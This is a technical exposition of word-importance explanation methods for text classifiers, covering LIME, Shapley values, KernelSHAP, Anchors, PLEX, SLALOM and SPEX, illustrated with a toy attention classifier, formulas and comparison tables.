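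The remaining words can also change rank abruptly, which a single list of leave-one-out scores cannot show. In one question that Feng and colleagues shortened, "advertisement" went from the most important word to the least important after they removed a single word that had seemed unimportant.

One response is to recalculate the scores after every removal, as Madsen and colleagues do in their faithfulness test. They also use beam search, which tries several masking orders at once and keeps the most promising, to find the order that damages the prediction fastest. On SST-2, beam search scored 56.4 and leave-one-out 51.6. Another response is to remove words in groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. A 20-word review has 20 single words, 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so methods that account for combinations in longer texts usually have to sample the subsets.

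## LIME and Shapley values

LIME and Shapley values both score words by comparing a model's outputs for many subsets of a text's words. LIME fits a linear model to a random sample of subsets, while a Shapley value averages a word's effect over all of them. Both methods produce an additive surrogate, which approximates the model's output as a constant plus the scores of the words that are present.

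### How LIME explains a text

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", in *Why Should I Trust You?* LIME looks for a simple model g that approximates the classifier f on inputs close to the one being explained, with a penalty if g is too complex for a person to read. For text, g is a linear model whose inputs record which words are present.

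In *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) set out what the software does by default. For a text with d distinct words, it takes the following steps:

1. It draws a number s between 1 and d, with every number equally likely, and removes s randomly chosen words. If a word occurs several times, every occurrence goes. It repeats this 5,000 times.
2. It records each shortened text as a mask z, a list of d ones and zeros for the words kept and removed.
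3. It runs the classifier on each shortened text and stores the output y, normally the probability of one class.
4. It gives each shortened text a weight π, which is larger the fewer words are missing:

   π = exp(−(1 − √(1 − s/d))² / 2ν²)

   The expression 1 − √(1 − s/d) is the cosine distance between the mask and a mask of all ones. The bandwidth ν controls how fast the weights fall, and its default is 0.25.
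5. It fits a linear model by ridge regression, which means choosing the coefficients β that minimise

   Σᵢ πᵢ (yᵢ − β₀ − Σⱼ βⱼzᵢⱼ)² + λ‖β‖²

The first part of this loss is the weighted squared error of the linear model, and the second part penalises large coefficients. The default λ of 1 has little effect, because the first part sums 5,000 errors and the texts that Mardaoui and Garreau study have only a few dozen distinct words. The coefficients β₁ to β_d are the importance scores. Ribeiro and colleagues also limit the explanation to a fixed number of words. They choose these words with the lasso, a regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refit the remaining coefficients.

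For a text of 20 distinct words, LIME gives a weight of 0.995 to a version with one word missing, 0.50 to a version with half the words missing, and 0.008 to a version with only one word left. Every number of removals is equally likely, so half of the samples have lost more than half of their words. LIME's "neighbourhood" of a review therefore consists largely of fragments, although the shortest ones have little weight.

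Removing every occurrence of a word at once suits a bag-of-words classifier better than a Transformer, which can treat the same word differently in two places. Lopardo and colleagues point out that the software has a setting that scores each occurrence separately.

### LIME on the toy classifier

The toy text "The dull superb" has only eight subsets, so the linear model can use all of them without sampling. With equal weights and no penalty, each coefficient is the average log odds of the four subsets that contain the word minus the average of the four that don't. For "superb" this is 1.75 − (−0.88) = 2.63. The coefficient is −1.82 for "dull" and −0.05 for "The", and the intercept is 0.06.

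The linear model's largest error is 0.31, for "The dull", where it predicts −1.81 and the classifier gives −1.50. For the full text, it predicts 0.81 instead of 0.75. More samples would not help, since the fit already uses every subset. The errors arise because a softmax average is not a sum of separate word effects. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly nonlinear model may have no faithful linear explanation, even near a single input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the samples and showing this to the user.

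The scores also depend on which output the linear model is fitted to. Fitting it to the probability of a positive review instead of the log odds gives coefficients of +0.001 for "The", −0.30 for "dull" and +0.49 for "superb". The two larger scores keep their signs and order, but "The" changes from slightly negative to slightly positive, so the sign of a score this close to zero does not show whether the word raises or lowers the classifier's output.

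### The limit coefficients

Because LIME samples at random, two runs on the same text can give different scores. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that the coefficients settle down as the number of samples grows, and they calculate the values that the coefficients approach. For word j, the limit is

βⱼ = (1/c) · (σ₁E[πf] + σ₂E[πzⱼf] + σ₃Σₖ≠ⱼ E[πzₖf])

Here E is the average over LIME's random removals, and c, σ₁, σ₂ and σ₃ are constants that depend only on the number of distinct words and the bandwidth. With a very large bandwidth, all samples have nearly the same weight, and the formula becomes much simpler. In the form that Lopardo and colleagues use, it is

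βⱼ ≈ 3 · (E[f | word j kept] − average over all words k of E[f | word k kept])

A word therefore gets a high score if the output is higher when that word is kept than when a typical word is kept. The factor of 3 corrects for a side effect of the sampling. If a particular word was kept, the number of removals was probably small, so each other word was also kept with a probability of about 2/3. In a linear model, keeping one word therefore raises the average output by only about a third of that word's weight relative to keeping another word, and multiplying by 3 restores the full weight.

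These formulas make it possible to check LIME on models whose correct explanation is known. If a model outputs 1 when a certain word is present and 0 otherwise, LIME's limit is 1 for that word and 0 for every other word. Mardaoui and Garreau also consider a decision tree that outputs 1 if a review contains "food" or both "about" and "everything". LIME gives these three words high scores, with "food" the highest, and gives the other words scores close to zero. The limit is also additive, so the explanation of a sum of two models is the sum of their explanations. This applies, for example, to a random forest, whose output is an average of many trees.

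The earlier *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) reached a similar result for a version of LIME for tabular data. For a linear function, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the function's gradient, but badly chosen settings can make LIME miss important features.

None of these checks involves a Transformer, and the guarantee about sampling is weak. The number of samples the proof requires grows with d⁹ · e^(10/ν²). For d = 20 distinct words and the default bandwidth ν, this exceeds 10⁸⁰, even without the constants omitted from the short form of the theorem. This is a worst-case bound, and in Mardaoui and Garreau's experiments 5,000 samples were enough for the scores to agree well with the theory. For an unfamiliar classifier, the practical test is to run LIME several times and see how much the scores vary.

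The bandwidth is a bigger problem because changing it changes the limit, which more samples cannot correct. In one of Mardaoui and Garreau's examples, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth and find the default unsatisfactory in many respects.

Papers do not always make clear which kernel width they used. Mihaila and colleagues give the default as 0.75, but the text version that Mardaoui and Garreau analyse uses 25 on the scale of its code, or ν = 0.25. On that scale, a width of 0.75 would reduce the weight of a 20-word text with one word missing from 0.995 to 0.003. Mihaila and colleagues also list several attempts to make LIME more stable, such as DLIME, which replaces random samples with a fixed neighbourhood, and BayLIME, which fits a Bayesian linear model. Most of these methods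 still mask tokens, so the classifier still receives unfamiliar inputs.

### Shapley values

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in cooperative game theory in the early 1950s as a way to divide a group's earnings among its members. In text classification, the members are the words and the earnings are the classifier's output. A word's effect depends on which words are already present, so the method adds the words one at a time in every possible order and averages the change each word causes in the output.

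The toy text has six orders:

| Order in which words are added | Change from "The" | Change from "dull" | Change from "superb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The, dull, superb | 0 | −1.50 | +2.25 |
| The, superb, dull | 0 | −1.65 | +2.40 |
| dull, The, superb | +0.50 | −2.00 | +2.25 |
| dull, superb, The | −0.11 | −2.00 | +2.86 |
| superb, The, dull | −0.60 | −1.65 | +3.00 |
| superb, dull, The | −0.11 | −2.14 | +3.00 |
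| Average (Shapley value) | −0.05 | −1.82 | +2.63 |

Each row adds up to 0.75, the difference in log odds between the full text and the empty text, so the averages do too. (To three decimals, they are −0.052, −1.824 and 2.626.)

Many orders lead to the same comparison. For example, the last word can join only the complete remainder of the text, however the earlier words were arranged. Grouping these orders gives the usual formula for a text with the set of words N, of size n:

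φⱼ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [F(S ∪ {j}) − F(S)]

The sum runs over all subsets S of N that do not contain word j, and F(S) is the output when only the words in S remain. The fraction is the share of orderings of the words in which exactly the words in S come before j. With three words, this share is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single word and 1/3 for the pair of other words.

"The" has the value 0 but a Shapley value of −0.05, because it dilutes the effect of the other words. Adding it after "dull" raises the log odds from −2.00 to −1.50, and adding it after "superb" lowers them from 3.00 to 2.40. The Shapley value averages these effects, which largely cancel out, so it is close to zero even though "The" noticeably influences the classifier for some subsets.

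Shapley values also improve on leave-one-out scores when evidence is redundant. Each word in the text "superb brilliant" had a leave-one-out score of 0 but has a Shapley value of 1.50, because it causes the whole change in log odds when it is added first and no change when it is added second.

### The axioms and what they leave open

The main argument for Shapley values is that they are the only scores that satisfy certain axioms. The classical version has four:

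- **Efficiency:** the scores add up to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty text.
- **Symmetry:** two words that make the same difference to every subset of the other words get the same score.
- **Null player:** a word that never changes the output gets 0.
- **Additivity:** if the output is the sum of two models' outputs, a word's score is the sum of its scores for the two models.

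In the toy classifier, "The" is not a null player, since removing it changes the output.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) apply this theory to a class of explanation methods that includes LIME. They replace the four axioms with three properties. Local accuracy requires the surrogate to match the model's output for the text itself. Missingness requires a score of 0 for any feature the text lacks. Consistency requires that a word's score not fall if the model changes so that the word's contribution grows or stays the same in every subset. They show that only Shapley values have all three properties, so any other additive method must violate local accuracy, consistency or both. The linear fit to the toy classifier violates local accuracy because it predicts 0.81 for the full text.

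This is a good reason to prefer Shapley values once the method of removing words is chosen, but the axioms do not specify that method. Suppose a mask token with weight 2 and value +1 replaces each removed word in the toy text. The Shapley values are then −0.18 for "The", −1.27 for "dull" and +1.20 for "superb". They satisfy all the axioms, but "dull" is now the most important word, and the values add up to −0.25 because three mask tokens alone have log odds of 1.

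Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the average output over inputs that share the remaining features. They also offer an approximation that treats the features as independent, which is seldom true of the words in a sentence. Sarpong and Commey note that the exact and approximate versions agree in general only if the features are independent. They also cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six explanation methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey argue that which explanation is correct usually depends on which axioms one prefers. This describes many of the disagreements between sound methods, but it is too pessimistic for a classifier with a known shortcut, where some scores are wrong.

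The axioms also do not establish that a user needs an average over all the orders in which words can be added. If a moderator wants to know how the classifier's output changes when one slang word is removed, the leave-one-out score measures that directly. The Shapley value mixes that effect with the word's effects in fragments of the message that nobody would send.

### KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in the same paper, calculates Shapley values with a linear regression like LIME's. They found that LIME's own weights, which its designers chose by intuition, do not produce Shapley values. The following weights do, provided that the regression has no penalty:

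π(S) = (n − 1) / [C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)]

C(n, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty text and the full text, so the linear model has to match the classifier's output on both exactly.

In the toy example, KernelSHAP gives each of the other six subsets a weight of 1/3, so it differs from the equal-weight fit only in that it must match the outputs for the empty and the full text. This is why the two sets of coefficients agree to two decimals. They can differ more for other classifiers. If a classifier's output is 1 when all three words are present and 0 otherwise, the equal-weight fit gives each word 1/4 and KernelSHAP gives each 1/3.

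For longer texts, KernelSHAP's weights differ greatly from LIME's. For a 20-word text, KernelSHAP gives a weight of 0.05 to each version with one word missing and each version with only one word left, and about one millionth to each version with ten words. LIME gives nearly full weight to versions with one word missing and almost none to those with only one word left. KernelSHAP therefore relies much more than LIME does on single words without context, where a classifier trained on whole reviews is least predictable.

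### Number of model calls

Exact Shapley values require the model's output for every subset of words. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that calculating them is NP-hard, so an efficient method for arbitrary models is unlikely to exist. In practice, software estimates the values by sampling. It can add the words in a limited number of random orders or fit the KernelSHAP regression to a limited number of subsets. Lundberg and Lee report that the regression needs fewer model calls for similar accuracy because it estimates all the scores together.

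The toy classifier shows how large the sampling error can be. Over the six orders, the change from "The" has a standard deviation of 0.32. With ten random orders, the standard error of its average is 0.32/√10 = 0.10, twice the score itself, so the estimate could easily have the wrong sign. With 100 orders, the standard error is 0.03. The error for "superb" is about the same, but it is small compared with that word's score of 2.63. Sampling therefore usually finds the strongest words with few orders but needs many more to rank the weak ones.

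The partition explainer, another method in the SHAP software, reduces the number of subsets by grouping the words in a tree. A natural tree for text joins neighbouring words into phrases and phrases into longer passages. The method first divides the output between the two largest groups, then divides each group's share between its two halves, and continues down to single words. At every step, it treats each of the other groups as either completely present or absent.

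If "The dull" forms one group in the toy text and "superb" the other, the first step needs only four outputs: for the full text, the empty text and each group alone. This step gives −1.88 to "The dull" and +2.63 to "superb". If the calculation stopped there and split the group's total equally, "The" would get −0.94. Continuing to single words corrects this to −0.05. According to *Partition explainer*, a notebook in SHAP's documentation, the method often leaves credit on whole groups when the number of calls is limited. The notebook recommends this for text, where a contiguous phrase can sensibly share a score. But a user may then mistake a phrase's score for evidence about each of its words.

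Scores calculated with such groups are not ordinary Shapley values. SHAP's *Exact explainer* notebook calls them Owen values, which apply the Shapley calculation first to groups and then within them. A contributor to the software objected on GitHub that the correct name is the Winter value when groups contain other groups. The scores depend on the tree as well as on the classifier.

According to the SHAP documentation, the number of calls with a balanced tree grows with the square of the text length, rather than doubling with each added word. The table compares the methods for texts without repeated words.

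| Method | Calls for 20 words | Calls for 500 words |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 21 | 501 |
| LIME, default setting | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Shapley values from 100 random orders | 1,902 | 49,902 |
| Partition explainer, balanced tree, run to the end | 300 | about 169,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,048,576 | about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ |

LIME makes the same number of model calls for long and short texts, but on long texts its estimates are noisier and each call takes longer. For a text with 500 distinct words, it has to estimate 500 coefficients from the same 5,000 outputs. One remedy is to score sentences first and then score only the words in the most important sentences.

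The time the calls take depends on the model. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop for 5,000 calls to a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, an image network. A BERT-sized classifier on a modern graphics processor can label many short texts at once, so LIME is practical for a single review. It is much less practical for every message on a large platform, or for a commercial language model that charges for each call.

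### Anchors

In 2018 Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published Anchors, a method for users who need a rule rather than a list of scores. It searches for a small set of words that, if kept in the text, should preserve the label with high probability, for instance 95%, when the method changes the other words. Among the sets that meet this threshold, it prefers those that apply to many texts.

In the toy text, "superb" is an anchor for the positive label under deletion, because all four subsets that contain it have log odds above 0. This rule is easier to use than a score of 2.63, since it specifies when it applies. But it leaves out "dull", which lowers the log odds considerably without changing the label. Like LIME, Anchors depends on how it changes the other words, so a rule that holds under deletion might fail if "not" could appear before "superb".

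Lopardo and colleagues describe a study by Thorne and colleagues (2019) that compared LIME and Anchors with attention weights for explaining an LSTM's predictions on natural language inference. The researchers kept the words that each method ranked as most important and checked how well these words supported predictions. LIME and Anchors gave more accurate explanations than attention weights.

### Amortised explainers

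An amortised explainer is a second model that learns to predict importance scores. It is trained on LIME or Shapley scores calculated for a set of texts, and can then explain new texts without thousands of calls to the classifier. Rahulamathavan, Farooq and De Silva (2025) built one, called *PLEX*, for BERT and RoBERTa classifiers that detect emotions, signs of depression and two kinds of fake news.

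PLEX takes the classifier's final vectors for a word and for the classification token. A small network transforms both in the same way, and the cosine similarity of the results, a number between −1 and 1, is the word's predicted score. For each task, the researchers trained one network on LIME scores and another on SHAP scores, using 400 sentences per class.

PLEX explained a short sentence in 0.52 seconds, compared with 5.67 seconds for LIME or SHAP with 256 altered sentences. Calculating the LIME scores for training took about an hour, and training each network took six. PLEX saves about five seconds per sentence, so it makes up for those seven hours after roughly 4,900 explanations, or fewer if LIME would otherwise use its default of 5,000 samples. The researchers also write that the computation needed for LIME and SHAP grows exponentially with sentence length, but this is true only of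 exact Shapley values, not of methods with a fixed number of samples.

PLEX is faster than LIME and SHAP but somewhat less accurate. In the emotion task, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word for nearly 80% of the sentences, but their top two words overlapped by only 55% and their top three by about 50%. In the depression task, PLEX and SHAP gave the same sign to more than 75% of the words, and to 98% of those with scores of at least 0.05 in absolute value. Removing PLEX's top words reduced the classifiers' accuracy about as much as removing LIME's or SHAP's. PLEX is therefore reasonable for screening large numbers of texts, but its scores can be no better than guesses for texts unlike its training sentences, and it reproduces the errors of the method it was trained to imitate.

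PLEX also needs the classifier's internal vectors, so it is a white-box method, even though it is trained on model-agnostic scores. Someone who has the vectors usually has the weights too, and could calculate integrated gradients with about 50 passes and no extra training.

### What LIME recovers from an attention layer

Lopardo and colleagues connect LIME to the inside of a Transformer. Their theorem concerns the one-layer model that the toy classifier simplifies, but with K heads whose outputs the model averages. It gives LIME's limit coefficient for a token j that occurs once:

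βⱼ ≈ constant · (1/K) Σ over heads of W(αⱼvⱼ − αₕvₕ)

Here W is the head's row of output weights, αⱼ is the token's attention weight and vⱼ is its value vector. This version of LIME replaces removed words with an "unknown word" token, and the index h refers to that token at the same position. αₕ is the attention weight it would have if every token in the text were replaced. LIME's score is proportional to the token's attention weight times its value vector, passed through the output layer, minus the same quantity for the replacement token.

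The theorem assumes that LIME uses many samples, a large bandwidth and a weak penalty, and that all tokens in the text are distinct. It also assumes that the values are bounded and that the unnormalised attention weights lie between two positive constants, so that no token can dominate the softmax. The model's input window must be large, and the text must fill only a small part of it, with T^ε tokens in a window of T positions, where ε is between 0 and 1.

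This last assumption matters more than it may seem to, because padding tokens fill the rest of the model's window and receive attention like any other token, whereas practical Transformers normally mask them out. Since padding receives most of the attention, replacing a word hardly changes the total of the unnormalised weights, and the softmax behaves almost like a plain sum. The proof's error terms, of order T^(−3/2) and T^(ε−2), then shrink faster than the scores, which are of order 1/T.

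In the toy classifier without padding, the attention-weighted values are 0, −0.75 and +1.50. LIME's values of −0.05, −1.82 and +2.63 are in the same order but clearly not proportional to them. If we add 97 padding tokens, each with weight 2 and value 0, and use the same token as the replacement, the attention-weighted values become 0, −0.030 and +0.059, and the linear fit gives 0.0001, −0.030 and +0.060. The formula is then almost exact, but "The" no longer has a noticeable effect, because it can't dilute an average that is mostly padding.

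These numbers are also evidence that the constant should be 1, not the 3/2 that Lopardo and colleagues give. In their proof, they treat every number of removals as equally likely even after assuming that word j remains, but small numbers of removals are more likely in that case. Correcting this gives a constant of 1, which agrees with Mardaoui and Garreau's result that LIME returns a coefficient of exactly 1 for a model that detects a single word. The mistake doesn't change the signs or ranking of the scores.

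Attention weights leave out the size and sign of a token's value, but LIME's scores reflect both through the product W·vⱼ. Gradients contain the same product of attention, value and output weights, along with other terms, so they share this advantage over attention.

Because of the second half of the formula, LIME gives a word a score close to 0 if its contribution is similar to that of the replacement token, even if both are large. If the "unknown word" token pushes the output towards "positive", a mildly positive word can get a negative score. Lopardo and colleagues consider a score near 0 reasonable when the two contributions are similar, but advise choosing the replacement token with care.

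They tested the formula on a one-layer model with a window of 256 tokens, trained on IMDb film reviews. For one review, the predictions matched LIME's default output well even though the review had repeated words (99 tokens, 71 distinct words). Over the whole test set, the average distance between the predicted and actual lists of scores was 0.808. The paper does not compare this figure with the typical size of the scores, so it is hard to tell how good the match is. The constant of 3/2 may account for some of the distance.

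There is much less evidence for deeper models. Lopardo and colleagues trained a classifier with six layers and six heads, which reached 82% accuracy on IMDb, and compared LIME's scores for one negative review with the average attention in the first layer. The correlation was −0.42, or 0.67 when they ignored the signs of LIME's scores. This shows some relationship between attention and LIME in one text but does not test the theorem, because the comparison leaves out the value vectors and the output layer. There is no comparable formula for what LIME's coefficients measure in a full BERT classifier, which has twelve layers, residual connections and feed-forward networks.

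## Additive scores and the softmax

LIME and Shapley values both summarise a classifier as a sum of word scores. Attention computes an average, which does not grow when more evidence of the same kind is added. Leemann and colleagues use this mismatch to prove that a Transformer without position embeddings cannot compute a non-trivial additive function of its tokens. This is the strongest theoretical objection to additive surrogates, because it suggests that they have the wrong form for the models they are meant to describe.

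### Repeating a word

The theorem covers models that add up one weight per token, as logistic regression does, and models in which a token's weight depends on its position. The only exceptions are models whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

The proof compares texts that repeat a single token. In the toy classifier, "superb" has log odds of 12/4 = 3, "superb superb" has 24/8 = 3, and "superb superb superb" has 36/12 = 3. An additive model that gives 3 for one copy and 0 for the empty text must give 6 for two copies and 9 for three.

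The same thing happens in a full Transformer without position embeddings. Every copy of the token has the same query, key and value, so each of k copies receives an attention weight of 1/k. The average of k identical value vectors is that same vector, so the residual addition and the feed-forward network receive the same input regardless of k. All positions hold identical vectors after the first layer, so the argument applies to every later layer. In a decoder, each copy averages only over itself and the copies before it, but the result is still the same vector.

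In practical models, position embeddings make the copies of a repeated token differ, and BERT also adds a classification token. Leemann and colleagues treat this token as ordinary, but the argument about repeated tokens fails when it is included. Suppose the toy model's average includes a classification token with weight 1 and value 0. The log odds are then 12/5 = 2.40 for "superb" and 24/9 = 2.67 for "superb superb", so the output depends on the number of copies.

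A later layer could recover an additive score from this average by dividing the log odds by the classification token's share of the attention. That share is 1/5 in the first text and 1/9 in the second, so the scores are 12 and 24. The same division gives −6 for "dull" and 6 for "dull superb".

Leemann and colleagues argue that no network of realistic size could undo the softmax in this way, because there are far more possible texts than input–output pairs it could store. But dividing by a share is a single rule, which a network can approximate without storing every text. The case against additivity in practical models therefore depends on experiments.

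### Transformers trained on additive data

To test real architectures, Leemann and colleagues generated texts whose true log odds are exactly the sum of their word weights. The vocabulary had ten words, including "perfect" (weight 1.5), "good" (0.6), "worst" (−1.5) and four neutral words. The texts averaged 15 words, and each label was drawn at random with the probability given by these log odds. They then trained versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on the texts, with up to 12 layers and the usual position embeddings.

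They then gave the models texts that consisted only of the word "perfect". The true log odds rise by 1.5 with each copy, and simple fully connected networks reproduced this increase with some error. The Transformers' outputs stayed almost constant, regardless of the number of layers.

A four-layer BERT shows the contradiction with just five texts:

| Text | Log odds |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
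| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

The first two rows imply that "perfect" adds nothing in second position. An additive model, even one with position-dependent weights, would therefore give "worst perfect" the same log odds as "worst", −2.6, but BERT gives 0.0.

These texts are unusual, however, because "perfect" made up only one word in twenty of the training data, which almost certainly included no text that contained nothing else. On ordinary texts, additive models did much better. Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model to the Transformers' outputs for 10,000 new texts like those used in training, and the mean squared error was between 0.20 and 0.51, depending on the architecture. The true log odds of such texts have a variance of about 5.6. If the Transformers' outputs vary about as much, the linear model misses only 4% to 9% of the variation. Most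 texts have a similar length, and for texts of equal length an average and a sum differ only by a constant factor.

Leemann and colleagues also explained the repeated texts with SHAP. Each "perfect" truly contributes 1.5, but the SHAP scores for BERT and GPT-2 were too high in short texts and too low in long ones. They present this as a failure to recover the true relationship, which is a serious problem for a scientist who uses a model to learn about the data but not clearly an error for someone who wants to understand the model. If BERT gives 0 for an empty text and 2.5 for either one or two copies, then scores of 2.5 for the single copy and 1.25 for each of the two correctly divide up the model's output.

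### Replacing words at fixed length

The proof compares texts of different lengths. LIME and SHAP often replace each removed word with a mask or "unknown word" token, which keeps the length fixed and can make the same classifier additive.

Suppose all n words in the toy classifier have the same weight a, and the replacement token also has weight a and has the value 0. If S is the set of words that remain, the sum of the weights is always na, so

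F(S) = Σ avⱼ / na = Σ vⱼ / n, summed over the words j in S

Each word contributes vⱼ/n whatever else is in the text, so the output is exactly additive. Deletion changes the denominator from n to the number of remaining words, |S|, so each word's contribution depends on how many others are left. The table shows both cases for "The dull superb", with the usual values of 0, −2 and +3 but equal weights.

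| Words kept | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 0 |
| dull | −2.00 | −0.67 |
| superb | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| The, dull | −1.00 | −0.67 |
| The, superb | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| dull, superb | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| The, dull, superb | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In the replacement column, every entry is the sum of its words' scores. In the deletion column, the scores for "dull" and "superb" add up to 1.00, but the entry for the pair is 0.50. Whether scores are additive therefore depends partly on how one removes words.

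The equality is no longer exact with unequal weights and a single replacement token, but the difference can be small. With the toy's original weights of 1, 3 and 4 and a replacement of weight 2 and value 0, "dull" alone gives −0.86 and "superb" alone gives 1.50. These sum to 0.64, while the classifier outputs 0.67 for the two together. Over all eight subsets, the best linear fit accounts for 99.5% of the variance in the log odds. Under deletion, the figure is 98.5%. The theorem rules out a perfect additive description of every text, but it still allows a close approximation for the altered versions of one text.

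The toy classifier is a favourable case because each word has the same value regardless of its neighbours. In BERT, "not" can change the vector at "dull" before the classifier uses it. No choice of replacement token makes this effect additive, and neither would having attention compute a sum instead of an average.

### Predicting outputs and ranking words

An additive surrogate can predict a classifier's output poorly and still rank the words usefully. Leemann and colleagues tested prediction and ranking separately.

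They tested how well each explanation predicted the change in the output when up to ten random tokens were deleted from a text. LIME, SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation all had similar errors, which may be close to the lowest possible for an additive explanation.

The ranking test adds tokens to a text in order of importance, or removes them in that order, and measures how quickly the prediction changes. The table gives results for IMDb reviews, averaged over two-layer versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2. Its last four numeric columns depend only on how a method ranks the tokens, not on the sizes of its scores.

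| Method | Adding words, average (lower is better) | Removing words, average (higher is better) | Adding words, GPT-2 only | Removing words, GPT-2 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.032 | 0.868 | 0.042 | 0.859 |
| SLALOM | 0.032 | 0.866 | 0.050 | 0.844 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.041 | 0.850 | 0.069 | 0.833 |
| LIME | 0.094 | 0.731 | 0.230 | 0.479 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.502 | 0.172 | 0.454 | 0.289 |

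SLALOM here is the version of the researchers' non-additive method that they designed for accurate predictions. SHAP matches it on average, although SHAP's scores are additive. LIME's average is weak because of its results on GPT-2. On BERT, it scored 0.024 for adding words, slightly better than SHAP's 0.026. (The original table for adding words is captioned as a deletion test, but it is clear from the text and appendix that words were added.)

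These tests have weaknesses, and their results can vary a lot, as the result for integrated gradients shows. In the medical study by Zhou and colleagues, integrated gradients did as well as SHAP. Still, the table is direct evidence that a method can rank words well by their importance to a Transformer even if the Transformer is not additive.

### Two scores per token

SLALOM, short for "softmax-linked additive log odds model", replaces the sum with a weighted average. Each token has a value v and an importance s, and the surrogate predicts

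F(t) = Σ αᵢv(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ))

A token's value is its log odds when it appears alone, and its importance determines how much weight it gets relative to other tokens. The toy classifier is a SLALOM with importances of ln 1 = 0, ln 3 = 1.10 and ln 4 = 1.39. Adding the same number to every importance doesn't change the output, so the method fixes their sum.

If a model has exactly this form, 2|V| − 1 queries recover all the scores of a vocabulary with |V| tokens. For the toy's three words, that means five queries:

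1. The three single words give the values directly: 0 for "The", −2 for "dull" and 3 for "superb".
2. "The dull" gives −1.5. Since "The" has the value 0, "dull" must have −1.5/−2 = 3/4 of the attention, or three times the weight of "The".
3. "The superb" gives 2.4, so "superb" has 2.4/3 = 4/5 of the attention, or four times the weight of "The".

If both words in a pair have the same value, the pair provides no information about the weights, so the procedure uses a different partner. For 20 distinct words, it needs 39 queries, while exact Shapley values need over a million.

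This shortcut is numerically unstable on real models, so Leemann and colleagues fit the scores to thousands of outputs instead. One version, SLALOM-eff, uses random pairs of tokens from the text, which makes each query fast. The other, SLALOM-fidel, uses copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted. With 5,000 samples on a small BERT-type model, SLALOM-eff took 2.0 seconds, SLALOM-fidel 3.8, LIME 3.9 and SHAP 11.6. Integrated gradients took 0.02 seconds.

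In the prediction test, SLALOM-fidel had up to 70% less error than the closest competitor, relevance propagation. Part of this advantage may come from the samples rather than the formula, because SLALOM-fidel is fitted to lightly shortened texts, much like those in the test, while LIME by default is fitted largely to fragments. The comparison on artificial data is fairer because the linear model and SLALOM were fitted to the same outputs. SLALOM's error there was 45% to 72% lower than the linear model's for BERT and DistilBERT and 11% to 34% lower for GPT-2, the decoder, which suggests that the softmax form itself does help.

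Two scores can also be more informative than one. In one review, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so it would look positive on its own but hardly count in a sentence. Leemann and colleagues examined the influential tokens in 15 reviews and found that their BERT classifier gave strongly negative values to words such as "somehow", "probably" and "surprised". They then changed a positive review's label to negative by making four small changes, such as adding some of these words, that left its content essentially the same. This is good evidence for the explanation, because it led to a correct prediction about the classifier.

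Many users will still want a single ranking. To produce one, Leemann and colleagues multiply the value by exp(s), a product they derive from the gradient of the surrogate. But the gradient for a token is αᵢ(vᵢ − F), and their last step drops the F. In the toy classifier, the product for "superb" is twice the size of the product for "dull", while the gradients are almost equal in size, at 1.12 and −1.03. The signs can also differ, since a mildly positive word in a very positive review has a positive product but a negative gradient, because it lowers the average.

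SLALOM has a more basic limit because its output is a weighted average, which always lies between the lowest and highest values in the text. If "not" and "dull" each have negative log odds on their own, SLALOM cannot give "not dull" positive log odds. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not cover the meaning of phrases.

### Scores for groups of words

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" to show why groups of words matter. Masking "never" changes the classifier's output from positive to negative, but methods that score each word separately give both "never" and "fails" positive scores and miss the double negative.

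In a simplified version, the log odds are +1 if both words are visible or both are masked, and −1 if only one is visible. Masking either word alone changes the label, but each word has a Shapley value of 0 because it lowers the log odds by 2 when it is unmasked first and raises them by 2 when it is unmasked second.

SPEX represents the output as a sum over groups of words T instead of single words:

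f(S) = Σ (−1)^|S∩T| F(T)

S is the set of visible words. Each group T has one coefficient, F(T). The formula adds F(T) if an even number of the group's words are visible and subtracts it if the number is odd. In the simplified example, the pair "never, fails" has a coefficient of 1 and every other group has a coefficient of 0.

A text of 1,000 words has 166 million groups of three, so a program cannot try them all. SPEX assumes that only a few groups have large coefficients, and it searches for them as follows:

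1. It builds 256 masks from random patterns and runs the model on each masked text. A transform of the 256 outputs gives 256 totals, and each group's coefficient goes into exactly one total. If few coefficients are large, many totals contain only one of them.
2. It repeats the batch with certain words switched from visible to masked or the reverse. Switching an odd number of a group's words reverses the sign of its coefficient. The pattern of signs over many such switches identifies the group.
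3. It chooses the switches with an error-correcting code of the kind used to send messages over noisy lines, so it can identify a group even if some signs are wrong.
4. It does this for three sets of random patterns and combines their estimates until the results settle.

With the paper's settings, a text with n parts requires about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n model calls, or about 38,000 for 1,000 parts.

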